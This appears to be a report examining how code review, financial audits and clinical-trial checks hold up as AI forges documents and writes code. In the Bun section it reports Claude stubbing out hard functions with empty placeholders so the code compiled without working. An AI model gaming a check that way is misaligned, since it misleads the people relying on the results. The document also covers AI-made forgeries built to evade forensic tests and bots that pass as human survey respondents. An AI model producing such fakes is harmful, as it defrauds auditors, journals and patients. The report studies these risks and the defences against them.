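These percentages understate the shift. The share of changes that no human reviewed had roughly tripled, and so had the total number of changes, so about nine times as many went in without human review. The number of changes with a written human comment also rose by about two-thirds, so people at the company were doing more careful reviewing in total, but on a smaller share of the code.

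*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar thinning of review across 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, much the same as in early 2024. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines on those changes, and only 36% as many on changes made with AI. An organisation that tracked only the share of changes reviewed might not notice this decline. Fewer comments could mean that the code had improved, that software was catching the simpler mistakes, or that people were reading less closely.

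### What a revert rate misses

The company's revert rate stayed flat even as AI came to write most of its code. He and his colleagues also found that developers weren't unusually likely to submit a bug fix in the week or two after merging an AI-authored change.

But engineers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is easier than fixing it. They may never notice a security flaw that nobody has exploited, or code that works but will be hard to modify in two years. They may also prefer to fix a change that other work already depends on, especially if AI makes fixes quick.

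A steady revert rate can therefore hide a growing problem. Suppose 30 of 1,000 changes are faulty and engineers revert 10 of them. Later they merge 3,000 changes, of which 150 are faulty, and revert 30. The revert rate is 1% both times, but the share of faulty changes rises from 3% to 5%, and the number of faulty changes left in the program rises from 20 to 120.

There is no evidence that this happened at the company, but He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of bug fixes per developer 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been using AI to clear old bugs, which would be an improvement, or they may have been repairing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they couldn't see the company's bug reports.

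The company would learn more from random audits, as a journal would. It could follow a sample of merged changes, including some that nobody had read, for a year or more and record every resulting repair, outage and security flaw.

### Replacing half a million lines in 11 days

For some work, tests can do most of what line-by-line reading used to do. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and its command-line program is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), explains how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. It took 11 days, and he estimates a small team would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

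The pull request added more than a million lines. Reading it at 500 lines an hour would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, enough to keep more than 150 reviewers busy at that pace.

Instead, Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. The tests are written in a third language, so they could run on the new version without translation. Rust's compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, also rejects many memory errors that Zig allows. Other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. Sumner read some of the output himself, and when he saw a recurring mistake, he usually changed the instructions rather than correcting the code.

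When Sumner asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced some of the difficult functions with empty placeholders, so the code compiled but didn't work. He changed the instructions so that the AI reviewers would reject such workarounds. By May 14 the new version had passed its tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

Anthropic put the new version into Claude Code, its programming tool, on June 17. Sumner says Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed." Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found signs that it contained the new version.

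This job was unusually well suited to tests because the old program already defined how the new version should behave. A new feature has no such reference, so someone has to decide what it should do and write the tests. If AI writes both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding, the code will pass the tests despite being wrong.

A version of Bun could also pass its tests and still have serious flaws. Sumner rewrote Bun because the old version kept having crashes and memory errors despite extensive testing. Rust prevents many of these problems, but not all. In one case an AI reviewer found that the new code would free the same memory twice, even though the code had compiled and looked plausible. And even if few users notice a change, it could still contain flaws that only an attacker would look for.

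### The work that continues after a fix

After a project fixes a vulnerability, everyone who uses the software has to install the new version. Stenberg points out that each vulnerability curl publishes creates work for security teams around the world, which is one reason he doesn't want to publish trivial ones. If 50,000 organisations each spent half an hour deciding what to do about a notice, they would spend 25,000 hours in total, far more than curl spent on the fix.

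Some users can't simply install the latest version of curl, because an update might break something else. Stenberg's team maintains older versions for them as a paid service. In September the team was preparing updates to three of these versions, with more than 100 security patches in total.

Attackers can use the same AI tools to find flaws, and Stenberg warned in April that they might do so before many projects had the time or staff to fix them. Delays in installing fixes give attackers more time.

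Sometimes people who want to install a fix can't. In 2026 a large American power infrastructure company asked Stenberg for help after its security software found an outdated copy of curl's library on a Windows computer. He couldn't replace the file, because thousands of Windows applications use the library and many install their own copy. A version built differently would probably have crashed the application that depended on it. The company had to identify that application and ask its developer for an update. If the developer no longer maintains the application, the old flaws will stay on the computer however quickly curl fixes them.

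## Financial audits: can auditors trust documents that AI can forge?

Auditors can't check a company's past sales by rerunning them, the way software projects can run a proposed change to see whether it works. They have to rely on documents, most of which come from the company itself. *Auditing in the age of AI fakes*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, describes this evidence as almost entirely digital. Companies send their auditors bank statements, invoices and shipping records as PDFs or spreadsheets, and AI can now produce convincing fakes of all of them.

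### How an audit works

Imagine a wholesaler with annual sales of $200 million and a pre-tax profit of $10 million. Its auditors begin with a risk assessment, working out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. If managers get a bonus for reaching a sales target, they may be tempted to invent customers or to count January's sales in December. The auditors would therefore plan extra work on sales recorded near the end of the year.

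Next they set materiality, the size of error that could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. A common rule of thumb is 5% of profit before tax, which would be $500,000 here. Auditors don't try to find every $2,000 mistake, although they do consider whether small mistakes add up to a material amount.

The wholesaler makes tens of thousands of sales, so the auditors test a sample. For each sale in the sample, they might ask for the customer's order, the shipping record and the invoice, then look for the payment on a bank statement. The sample could easily miss a few false entries.

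The auditors also ask the wholesaler's bank how much money the wholesaler has, and ask some customers how much they owe it. These external confirmations are particularly useful against forgery. AI can produce an order, a shipping record and an invoice for a $1 million sale that never happened, but the wholesaler also has to record the $1 million somewhere in its books. The bank can contradict the record if the money is listed as cash, and the supposed customer can deny owing it if it is listed as a debt.

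At the end of the audit, the auditors ask the company to correct the errors they found and give their opinion on the accounts. If they couldn't get enough evidence about something important, they have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

### What auditors must do about fakes

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, an auditor is "not expected to be an expert in document authentication." Auditors have to change their plans only if something suggests that a document is fake, or that someone has changed its terms without telling them. This rule relies on the detectability assumption, because the duty begins with a suspicion that a good forgery may never arouse.

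A newer paragraph of the standard, .10A, applies even when nothing looks wrong. It covers electronic information that a company received from someone else and passed on to its auditor, such as a PDF bank statement. Auditors must find out where the information came from and how the company received and stored it. They must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should have prevented changes.

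The paragraph applies to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). For most companies that means the 2026 accounts, which auditors will finish in early 2027, so auditors have little experience applying it yet. The CAQ, which represents American audit firms, wrote in July 2025 that firms needed clearer instructions on how to apply the paragraph, and that informal talks with PCAOB staff were not enough (CAQ, 2025). The PCAOB issued a policy statement that September, and its staff have published worked examples.

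Even if auditors apply .10A well, a test for changes made by the company won't catch an invoice that a supplier forged before sending it.

Confirmation has its own standard, AS 2310. The PCAOB replaced the previous version after more than 30 years, partly because companies and banks now communicate electronically and often through intermediaries. The new standard applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. Auditors must confirm cash held by third parties or look it up directly at the source. They must also choose whom to ask, send the requests and receive the replies themselves, so that the company can't interfere.

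Many other countries use international auditing standards. The revised international standard on fraud, ISA 240, applies to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2026, which in most cases means starting with the 2027 accounts. It still requires auditors to investigate when something suggests that a document isn't authentic.

### Who finds fraud now

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds that people committed against their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them and internal auditors 15%. External auditors exposed only 2–3%, although 83% of the organisations had their accounts audited.

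Those figures make external audits look worse than they are. About 90% of the cases involved staff stealing or misusing their employer's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. At the imaginary wholesaler, a theft of that size would be a fifth of the materiality threshold, so the auditors wouldn't have designed their tests to find it. Most frauds using fake expense receipts are also too small for auditors to design tests around, however good AI has made the receipts. In the ACFE's cases, expense frauds typically cost $36,000 and lasted 18 months.

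Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud that external audits are meant to catch. These frauds typically cost $1 million and lasted two years, long enough for at least one annual audit. The ACFE doesn't report who discovered this type of fraud, but external auditors would have found at most about half of these cases even if every fraud they exposed was of this kind.

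The sample is also biased because it includes only frauds that someone discovered and an ACFE member chose to report. It can't include frauds that people decided not to attempt because they expected an audit.

The fraudsters in these cases created fake paper documents 39% of the time and altered genuine ones 33% of the time. They created fake electronic documents in 28% of cases and altered electronic ones in 28%, and some cases involved more than one of these methods. The ACFE doesn't report how many fraudsters used AI, but many forged documents on paper, where AI is less help. AI may let these people work faster, but it could matter more to people who previously lacked the skill to forge documents.

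### What people notice in a forged document

In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors and gave each a loan applicant's file of bank statements, payslips and tax forms. All 134 documents were forgeries, which AI agents had made from 47 genuine documents by changing the names, addresses and identifying numbers but not the amounts. The freelancers knew they were taking part in research but not that the documents were forged.

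The reviewers returned 132 judgements. In 14 of these (10.6%), the reviewer mentioned a real sign of forgery, and in 12 of those 14 also called the document suspicious. All 14 signs were mismatched numbers, such as an account number that differed between a statement's summary and its details. The researchers had knowingly left the mismatches in.

Reviewers reported mismatches within a single document in 9 of 23 judgements, but mismatches between two documents in only 5 of 78. They found no sign of forgery in any of the 31 cases where the numbers were consistent.

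Some reviewers also thought a document looked wrong, but the visual flaws they noticed were never actual changes. In seven judgements they mentioned transactions that seemed cropped or backgrounds that didn't match, but the genuine statements had the same layout and shading. Reviewers suspected three other documents only because of unusual features in the originals, such as a large transfer from a savings product.

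Three reviewers are far too few to establish that auditors miss nine forgeries in ten, and these three had little reason to be thorough. Each was paid $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, or about one to four minutes per document. Ren and colleagues included no genuine documents, so nobody knows how many of those the reviewers would have called suspicious. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result through their ties to Scam AI, which sells tools for detecting forged documents.

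An auditor also has more to compare a document with. A bank statement should agree with the company's own records, and an invented payment should show up in the balance that follows it. The experiment couldn't test whether checking the arithmetic would expose a forgery, because the AI agents hadn't changed any amounts. More usefully, it found that comparing numbers sometimes worked and looking for visual flaws never did.

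A larger study did include genuine images. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had six AI image generators make a matching fake of each one. Then 136 members of the public each judged 20 images, half of them fake, and were right 64.8% of the time. Against the two best generators they did no better than chance, recognising 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes. (The four AI models in the study never rejected a real photograph, but missed most of the better fakes.)

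Participants were unusually suspicious of receipts. They missed 29.1% of the fake ones, one of the lowest rates for any type of image, but they also took 51.3% of the real ones for fakes.

 

The false alarms matter more. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 receipts are fake. Someone with these error rates would flag about 14 of the fakes and about 503 genuine receipts, so fewer than 3% of the flags would be right. That share might be higher in practice, because the participants knew that some images could be fake and may have been warier than usual. They also couldn't zoom in and didn't need any training to take part.

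Spending longer on an image didn't seem to help. Participants were right in 72% of their fastest judgements, which took about 12 seconds, and in 61% of their slowest, which took about two minutes. They probably spent longer on the harder images, but the extra time didn't make up for the difficulty.

### When software decides where to look

Accounting Today's article argues that auditors can't check every file in depth because audits would become unworkable. Checking 5,000 documents for 20 minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, while checking 3% of them would take only 50. The article recommends using software to pick out the riskiest 2–5%, along with auditors' instinct that something looks off. But the experiments give little support for relying on instinct about how a document looks, and software can direct auditors to the right documents only if the fraud leaves something unusual in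 the data.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a company could avoid leaving such signs. They used the M-score, a formula that combines eight ratios from a company's accounts, such as how much customers owe relative to sales. A score above −1.78 suggests that the company may be manipulating its earnings. Investors and regulators use formulas like this to decide which companies to examine more closely.

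The researchers took the accounts of 402 companies with confirmed frauds. An algorithm then searched for changes to the figures that would both raise earnings per share and lower the M-score. It found such changes in 49–66% of the yearly accounts, depending on how large the changes were allowed to be.

Raff and colleagues report that in about half of cases a company could inflate its earnings by 100–200% while cutting its fraud score by 15%. The average increases are smaller, equivalent to raising earnings of $1.00 a share to between about $1.39 and $1.81, but they would still mislead investors badly.

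No auditor took part in this simulation. A company that reported the altered figures would still need stock, customers and bank balances to match them, and its auditors could ask for evidence of all three. Raff and colleagues also point out that the formula held up better against this kind of attack than many AI systems do. The result is a reason not to be reassured by a good fraud score, but it doesn't show that such accounts would survive an audit.

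Auditors may also fail to act on a warning the software does give them. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment in which 173 audit practitioners read about a data test that showed a possible sign of fraud in a company's sales. Some were told to imagine that they had developed the test, and others that they had inherited it from a colleague. Of those who imagined developing it, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. Only 26% of those who imagined inheriting it said more work was needed.

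A memo explaining how the colleague had developed the test raised the figure to 34%. Such a memo takes little effort to write, but it closed less than a third of the gap. Although the experiment wasn't about AI, almost everyone who uses an AI tool at an audit firm will be using something that other people built, so firms have reason to check whether the same thing happens with AI tools.

### Asking the bank

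If auditors can't reliably spot forged documents by eye or with software, they can get the information from someone other than the client. This exposed a fraud by Russell Wasendorf, founder of the Iowa futures broker Peregrine Financial, who had forged bank statements for almost 20 years to hide the loss of more than $200 million of customers' money. When people wrote to the bank to confirm the balances, the letters went to an address he controlled. The fraud came to light in July 2012, as the industry's self-regulator was starting to get balances from banks electronically.

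Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how confirmation can fail. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the assets it had reported, probably didn't exist. A trustee was supposed to be managing the money for Wirecard in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said Wirecard wasn't a customer and that documents showing the balances were fake. The company filed for insolvency within days.

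Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, and didn't directly ask a Singapore bank about large sums it supposedly held for the company. EY said there were clear signs of an elaborate fraud involving several parties, and that even very thorough audits may not uncover collusion. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

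EY had evidence from a third party, but it came from the trustee rather than the bank. None of this required AI, and a better forgery would not have changed what the bank could have told EY.

Direct evidence is also limited in what it can cover:

| Figure in the accounts | Who can confirm it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | The bank | The company may have borrowed the money for a few days |
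| Money owed by customers | The customers | They may be unable to pay, or have a secret right to return the goods |
| Loans | The lenders | The company may have other lenders that it hasn't mentioned |
| Goods in an outside warehouse | The warehouse operator | Nobody may want to buy them |
| The value of an unfinished project | Nobody | The value depends on forecasts |

The auditors' workload depends largely on how many customers reply to their requests. Suppose that auditors spend half an hour on each of 50 requests, and three hours on other tests whenever a customer doesn't answer. The work takes 55 hours if 40 customers reply, but 130 hours if only 15 do. The other tests often involve invoices and shipping records from the company, which brings back the risk of forgery. Auditors can reduce that risk by looking for the customer's later payment in records they get directly from the bank.

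A forger may also try to answer the auditors' request. AI makes it easier to fake a convincing email from a bank or build a website for an invented customer, so auditors need to find the contact details themselves instead of taking them from the company. This is fairly easy for banks, but it is harder to establish that a small foreign customer is a real business and that the person replying works there.

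A confirmation is unreliable if the person who gives it is part of the fraud. A real customer can confirm a false debt as a favour, and a dishonest bank employee can confirm a false balance. In the ACFE's cases, frauds involving three or more people caused a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for those committed by one person.

Accomplices can expose a fraud by talking. If each of three accomplices has a 10% chance of talking in any given year, the chance that all of them stay silent for two years is 53%. A forger who can satisfy auditors with AI-made documents may need no accomplices, which could reduce the number of tips, and tips now expose more frauds than anything else. If auditors ask banks and customers directly to confirm the records, the forger has to involve other people again.

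## Clinical trials: does the need for real patients protect the check?

A clinical trial involves many people who could contradict a forger. Patients come to appointments, nurses take blood, pharmacists hand out the drug and laboratories keep their own results. AI can invent patients' records, but no hospital will have treated those patients. This exposes the forgery only if someone checks with the hospital, which doesn't happen for many trials.

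### What each safeguard can catch

Suppose a company plans to test a blood pressure drug on 400 people. It registers the trial in a public database, stating that it will judge the drug by the patients' blood pressure after six months. If the drug doesn't lower blood pressure but seems to improve sleep, the company may be tempted to publish a paper about sleep. Anyone can spot the switch, but only by comparing the paper with the registered plan. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that examined 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that the researchers running them had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so.

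Next, a computer assigns each patient at random to the drug or a placebo, so that the two groups differ only by chance before treatment. The trial is also blinded, so neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. Otherwise, hope could affect how a patient feels and how a doctor reads a borderline result. Randomisation and blinding mainly reduce unintentional bias, and they don't stop a nurse from making up readings to save time. But a nurse who doesn't know which patients got the drug can't favour it, so the made-up readings are more likely to hide a real benefit than to create a false one.

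Monitors have a better chance of catching made-up readings because they also see patients' medical records. Even when the company pays the monitors, it has good reason to want to know early if a hospital is sending bad data. If the company applies for approval, the regulator can send its own inspectors to check the same records.

### How many sites inspectors visit

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly inspects trials after they finish, when a company applies to sell the drug. A trial may have dozens or hundreds of sites, each run by a doctor. *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how the FDA chooses which sites to inspect. Software ranks the doctors on 23 risk factors, such as how many patients they enrolled, how well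 the drug seemed to work and whether anyone has complained. FDA staff then pick from the ranking, though no law requires them to inspect any site.

The HHS Office of Inspector General (2007), which oversees the FDA's parent department, estimated that the FDA inspected 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The share is probably still small, because the FDA had only about 100 inspectors for this work when GAO studied the programme, and one FDA database listed more than 350,000 doctors who had run trials since the 1990s. Inspections peaked in 2017 and then declined. Officials blamed the decline on the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, describes more recent enforcement as steady.

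Inspecting 1% of sites protects a large trial better than it sounds, because one dishonest site has little effect on the overall result. Suppose a trial has 100 sites with 20 patients each. Half the patients at each site get a drug that does nothing, and 30% of patients recover with or without it. One dishonest doctor reports that all ten patients on the drug recovered and none of the other ten did. The recovery rate over the whole trial becomes 30.7% with the drug and 29.7% without it, a difference too small to be convincing. If that doctor's site were the entire trial, the reported rates would be 100% and 0%.

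A dishonest company could do more damage by altering the figures after all the hospitals have sent them in. But inspectors can compare the company's figures with the hospitals' own records, so they need to visit only a few hospitals. If the company altered the data from a fifth of the hospitals, inspectors who visited five at random would have a 67% chance of visiting at least one whose data had been altered.

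Large trials also let software compare sites. In 2024 the FDA signed a three-year agreement with CluePoints, a company whose software looks for sites with unusual data. A trial at a single hospital can't be checked this way. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) examined trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* and found that every trial it judged problematic was a single-centre trial.

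Many single-centre trials, such as a comparison of two old anaesthetics, are never submitted to a drug regulator, so an inspector is unlikely to visit. Their results can still affect patients. Mo and colleagues cite a study that traced 1,330 retracted trials into 847 systematic reviews, which pool the results of many trials. Evidence from 68 distorted reviews had reached 157 clinical guideline documents, and only 5% of the reviews were corrected after a retraction.

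### What one journal found when it asked for the data

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Devon and an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined every randomised trial submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports how much more false data he found when he had individual participant data. He called a trial a "zombie" if its data were so bad that he would have expected a retraction had it been published.

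| | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual participant data available | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Summary only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The data Carlisle counted as false included copied figures, repeated blocks of numbers, impossible values and wrong calculations, some of which were honest mistakes rather than fraud. He acknowledges that the zombie category depended on his own judgement.

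The trials in the first row were also not a random sample. At first Carlisle asked for data only when something looked suspicious, and he found false data in 8 of those 16 trials. In 2019 the journal began routinely asking for data when authors came from one of seven countries that submitted many papers, including China, Egypt and Japan. He still found false data in 59 of the 137 trials whose data he saw after that change. The rates varied widely between countries, and he wondered whether he had looked harder where he expected trouble. So 44% isn't a reliable estimate for trials in general, but 2% is almost certainly far too low.

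A trial's summary can hide copied data. Carlisle edited one trial report through five revisions before *Anaesthesia* published it in March 2019. The journal then asked for the data, and when he sorted the spreadsheet by age, height and weight, he found that someone had copied whole segments of it. In another case, he noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision, and the authors said that a medical student had made the numbers up.

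Fabricating these trials didn't require a chatbot, which supports the view that the old checks caught little fraud, at least when reviewers saw only summaries. Rejecting the trials didn't keep all of them out of the literature. Carlisle later found that journals had published 24 of the trials with false data, including 15 of the zombie trials.

Carlisle spent more than 24 hours checking the spreadsheet of the trial that his journal had already published, and a new trial was arriving about every two days. He thinks most journals could manage such checks by employing a part-time analyst and automating some of the work.

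Getting the data may be easier than journals fear. Bramley (2025), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, reports that when *Anaesthesia* requested data for trials that had passed the editors' first screening, 59 of 68 sets of authors sent them. After the request, six reported errors in their own papers before anyone had pointed to a problem. Only one withdrew, compared with half the authors in the case Mastroianni describes. But Bramley checked whether the data arrived in a usable form, not whether they were true.

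### How statistics expose invented patients

Some tests need only the published summary, such as GRIM, which looks for impossible averages. If 20 patients each rate their pain as a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05. It can't be 3.47, because the scores would have to add up to 69.4. A failed test is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove fraud, because the impossible average may come from a typing error.

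Another test checks whether patients were assigned to groups at random. Random assignment should leave the two groups slightly different in age, height and weight before treatment, so groups that differ too much or match too closely suggest that it didn't happen. Carlisle ran this test on 5,087 published trials and found extreme results in more than 80 of them, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal.

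But the test misses most false data. Among the trials with false data that Carlisle found at *Anaesthesia*, 84% had unremarkable differences between the groups. The test also raises some false alarms. Of the 526 trials, 25 had results so unusual that chance alone should have produced only about five such trials.

Individual participant data contain many more patterns to test. In real records, taller patients tend to weigh more, some people miss appointments, and planned operations rarely happen on a Sunday. The last digits of precise measurements should be spread fairly evenly, but people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. An analyst can also look for runs of figures that repeat further down the spreadsheet. A real dataset may have one or two oddities, so the analyst looks for several and then asks the authors to explain them.

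All these tests look for mistakes people make when they invent data. Mo and colleagues warn that GRIM and similar tools won't flag data that are plausible and correctly summarised.

### Can AI invent data that look real?

An Italian team that included Andrea Taloni had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent a dataset for a fictional trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. A news report in *Nature* suggested that such models would make it very easy to fake data. The researcher Matthias Wjst disagreed in Science Surf's *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* He got the dataset from the team and quickly found seven flaws. For example, it had no missing values, some patients' names didn't match their sex, and surgeons had supposedly done planned operations at weekends. He also pointed out that an investigating committee would find no trial registration or backup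 copy of the data.

Wjst then joined the team for a second study, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025), which he presents in Science Surf's *Fighting AI with AI*. In November 2024, the team used GPT-4o to invent data for three fictional studies of eye treatments. They made 12 "unrefined" datasets with the ordinary model and 12 "refined" ones with a version they had customised to avoid signs of fabrication. They ran 304 statistical tests on each group and also looked for unrealistic patient records.

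| | Unrefined | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 12 | 12 |
| Tests that found signs of fabrication | 103 of 304 (33.9%) | 14 of 304 (4.6%) |

Taloni and colleagues describe this as 29.3% fewer signs of fabrication, but that figure is a drop in percentage points. The number of signs fell by 86%. Four of the 12 refined datasets passed as authentic, while the other eight still had suspicious distributions or other problems.

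Wjst's objection therefore holds only for careless fakes, and other work is consistent with this. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* compared data invented by GPT-4o with real surgical records and found a close match when the researchers gave the model statistical guidance. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master's Thesis*, experienced researchers easily got a dataset that looked sound, but some variables turned out to have unrealistic distributions on closer inspection.

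A real forger might do worse than Taloni's team, who are specialists and knew which tests their data would face. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones are much better at statistics. Before AI, a convincing fake took statistical skill that many dishonest authors evidently lacked, judging by how crude some of Carlisle's cases were. With AI, the proportion of fakes he could catch may fall, even if the number of fakes stays the same.

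The experiment tested only spreadsheets, though. A visit to the hospital where the patients were supposedly treated would have exposed all four datasets that passed. A journal could ask the hospital to confirm a random sample of patients, much as an auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance. Privacy rules would complicate this, and a dishonest colleague might falsely confirm the patients, but the forger would then need a human accomplice.

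It's hard to say how much inspections reduce fraud. The FDA rated 3% of its trial inspections between 2012 and 2020 as finding serious deficiencies, while Carlisle considered 26% of trials with available data fatally flawed. But inspectors look for broken rules at a particular site, while Carlisle looked for false patterns in a whole dataset. The FDA's threshold for a serious rating may also be high. Some inspectors told GAO they were frustrated that problems they had found, such as doctors not following the trial's plan, didn't lead to more serious ratings.

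### When the participants are fake

Some trials are run online, with no hospital to visit. Researchers testing a sleep app, for example, can recruit people through a website, assign them at random and ask them to report how they slept. Even if the researchers are honest, some participants may be bots, or people who don't have insomnia but want the payment.

Bots used to give themselves away with careless or contradictory answers. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, built an AI system that can answer survey questions by itself, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. He published the study in the science journal *PNAS* in 2025. In the abstract, reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he rejects the assumption "that a coherent response is a human response."

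Westwood studied surveys, so his experiment doesn't show how many bots take part in clinical trials. Faking participation in a trial that lasts months takes more work than faking answers to a ten-minute questionnaire, though the tedium wouldn't deter a bot.

Even a moderate number of bots could ruin a trial. Suppose the sleep app's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than the alternative's, but 30% of the participants in each group are bots whose answers don't depend on which app they got. The apparent benefit shrinks to 7 points, and the researchers need about twice as many participants to detect it reliably. Bots could also create a false benefit if they can tell which app is new and report the improvement people would expect.

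Researchers can guard against this by meeting participants at least once, or by using evidence that a bot can't supply, such as a blood sample or a pharmacy's prescription record. Each check makes an online trial slower and more expensive, and may put off people who live far away or have little time. A trial that needs a blood test already has some protection, while one that relies entirely on typed answers has almost none.

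### Why more drugs would mean a queue for patients

AI can design a molecule in much less time than it takes to test one. Testing whether a drug prevents strokes over three years still requires following patients for three years. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), Prasad and Makary, two senior FDA officials, cite estimates that a pivotal trial, the kind meant to establish that a drug works, costs $30 million to $150 million.

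A shortage of patients may limit trials more than a shortage of money. Suppose 2,000 people with a disease are willing to join a trial each year and each trial needs 500, so researchers can start four trials a year. If AI raises the number of drugs ready for testing from four a year to eight, the queue will grow by four drugs a year. This could happen only if AI produces drugs good enough to reach late trials.

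There are three obvious ways to shorten the queue, and each gives up some protection:

- A synthetic control arm replaces the patients on a placebo or standard treatment with data from earlier patients or a statistical model. In the example, each trial would need only 250 new patients, so researchers could start eight a year. But without randomisation, the new patients may do better because they were healthier or had better care.
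- A surrogate endpoint replaces the result patients care about with one that appears sooner, such as a tumour shrinking instead of a longer life. A drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient.
- A regulator can ask for one pivotal trial instead of two, which frees patients for other drugs but makes it easier for a lucky result to win approval.

A synthetic control arm also makes it possible to rig a trial without inventing patients. Inspectors can compare the treated patients' data with hospital records, but the control group's data may come from old databases that different people compiled for other purposes. If the researchers choose which of those past patients to include after seeing the results, they can make a useless drug look good.

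### What the FDA has changed

In February 2026 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that the agency's new default for approving drugs would be one pivotal trial with confirmatory evidence. That evidence might come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, or from similar drugs. The law had allowed such approvals since 1997, and the FDA had already approved many drugs this way, especially for cancer.

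Prasad and Makary acknowledge that a second trial reduces false positives. By the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance (2.5%) of appearing to work in one trial, and about a 6 in 10,000 chance (0.025²) of appearing to work in two. They argue that this added protection matters less now that scientists understand how drugs work before testing them, and that two badly designed trials offer less assurance than one good one.

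How much it matters depends on how many of the drugs going into trials work. The table assumes a trial detects an effective drug 90% of the time, and leaves out confirmatory evidence.

| Drugs that work, out of 1,000 tested | Share of successful drugs that don't work, after one trial | After two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 58% | 4% |

One trial may be enough if AI makes drug candidates better, but if it mainly produces more of them, a single trial could let through many that don't work, unless the confirmatory evidence is strong enough to rule them out. A second trial run by different people would also make it harder for one group's errors or fabricated data to determine the result.

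The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 addresses part of this problem. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient when a drug was unlikely to work in the first place. The FDA may accept weaker statistics when other evidence is strong. In the draft, the FDA also expects the single trial to run at several sites and have a control group that gets current standard care.

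The draft gives companies little support for replacing that control group. Data on how a disease usually progresses without treatment can support a trial, but mainly as confirmatory evidence. In the draft, the FDA also prefers clinical endpoints to surrogates where clinical endpoints are feasible. The FDA has moved towards fewer trials but remains cautious about synthetic controls and surrogates for ordinary drugs. Treatments for very rare diseases are a partial exception, because there may not be enough patients for a randomised trial. Jensen (2026), in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, reported a new framework for these treatments in October.

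None of this shows that AI has overwhelmed clinical trials. Prasad and Makary justify the change with lower costs, faster approvals and better biology, and don't mention a queue of AI-designed drugs. They predict "a surge in drug development", but Worst Pills, Best Pills, a drug safety publication, points out that they cite no evidence for it. If every drug needed one pivotal trial instead of two, the number of drugs could double without increasing the number of pivotal trials.

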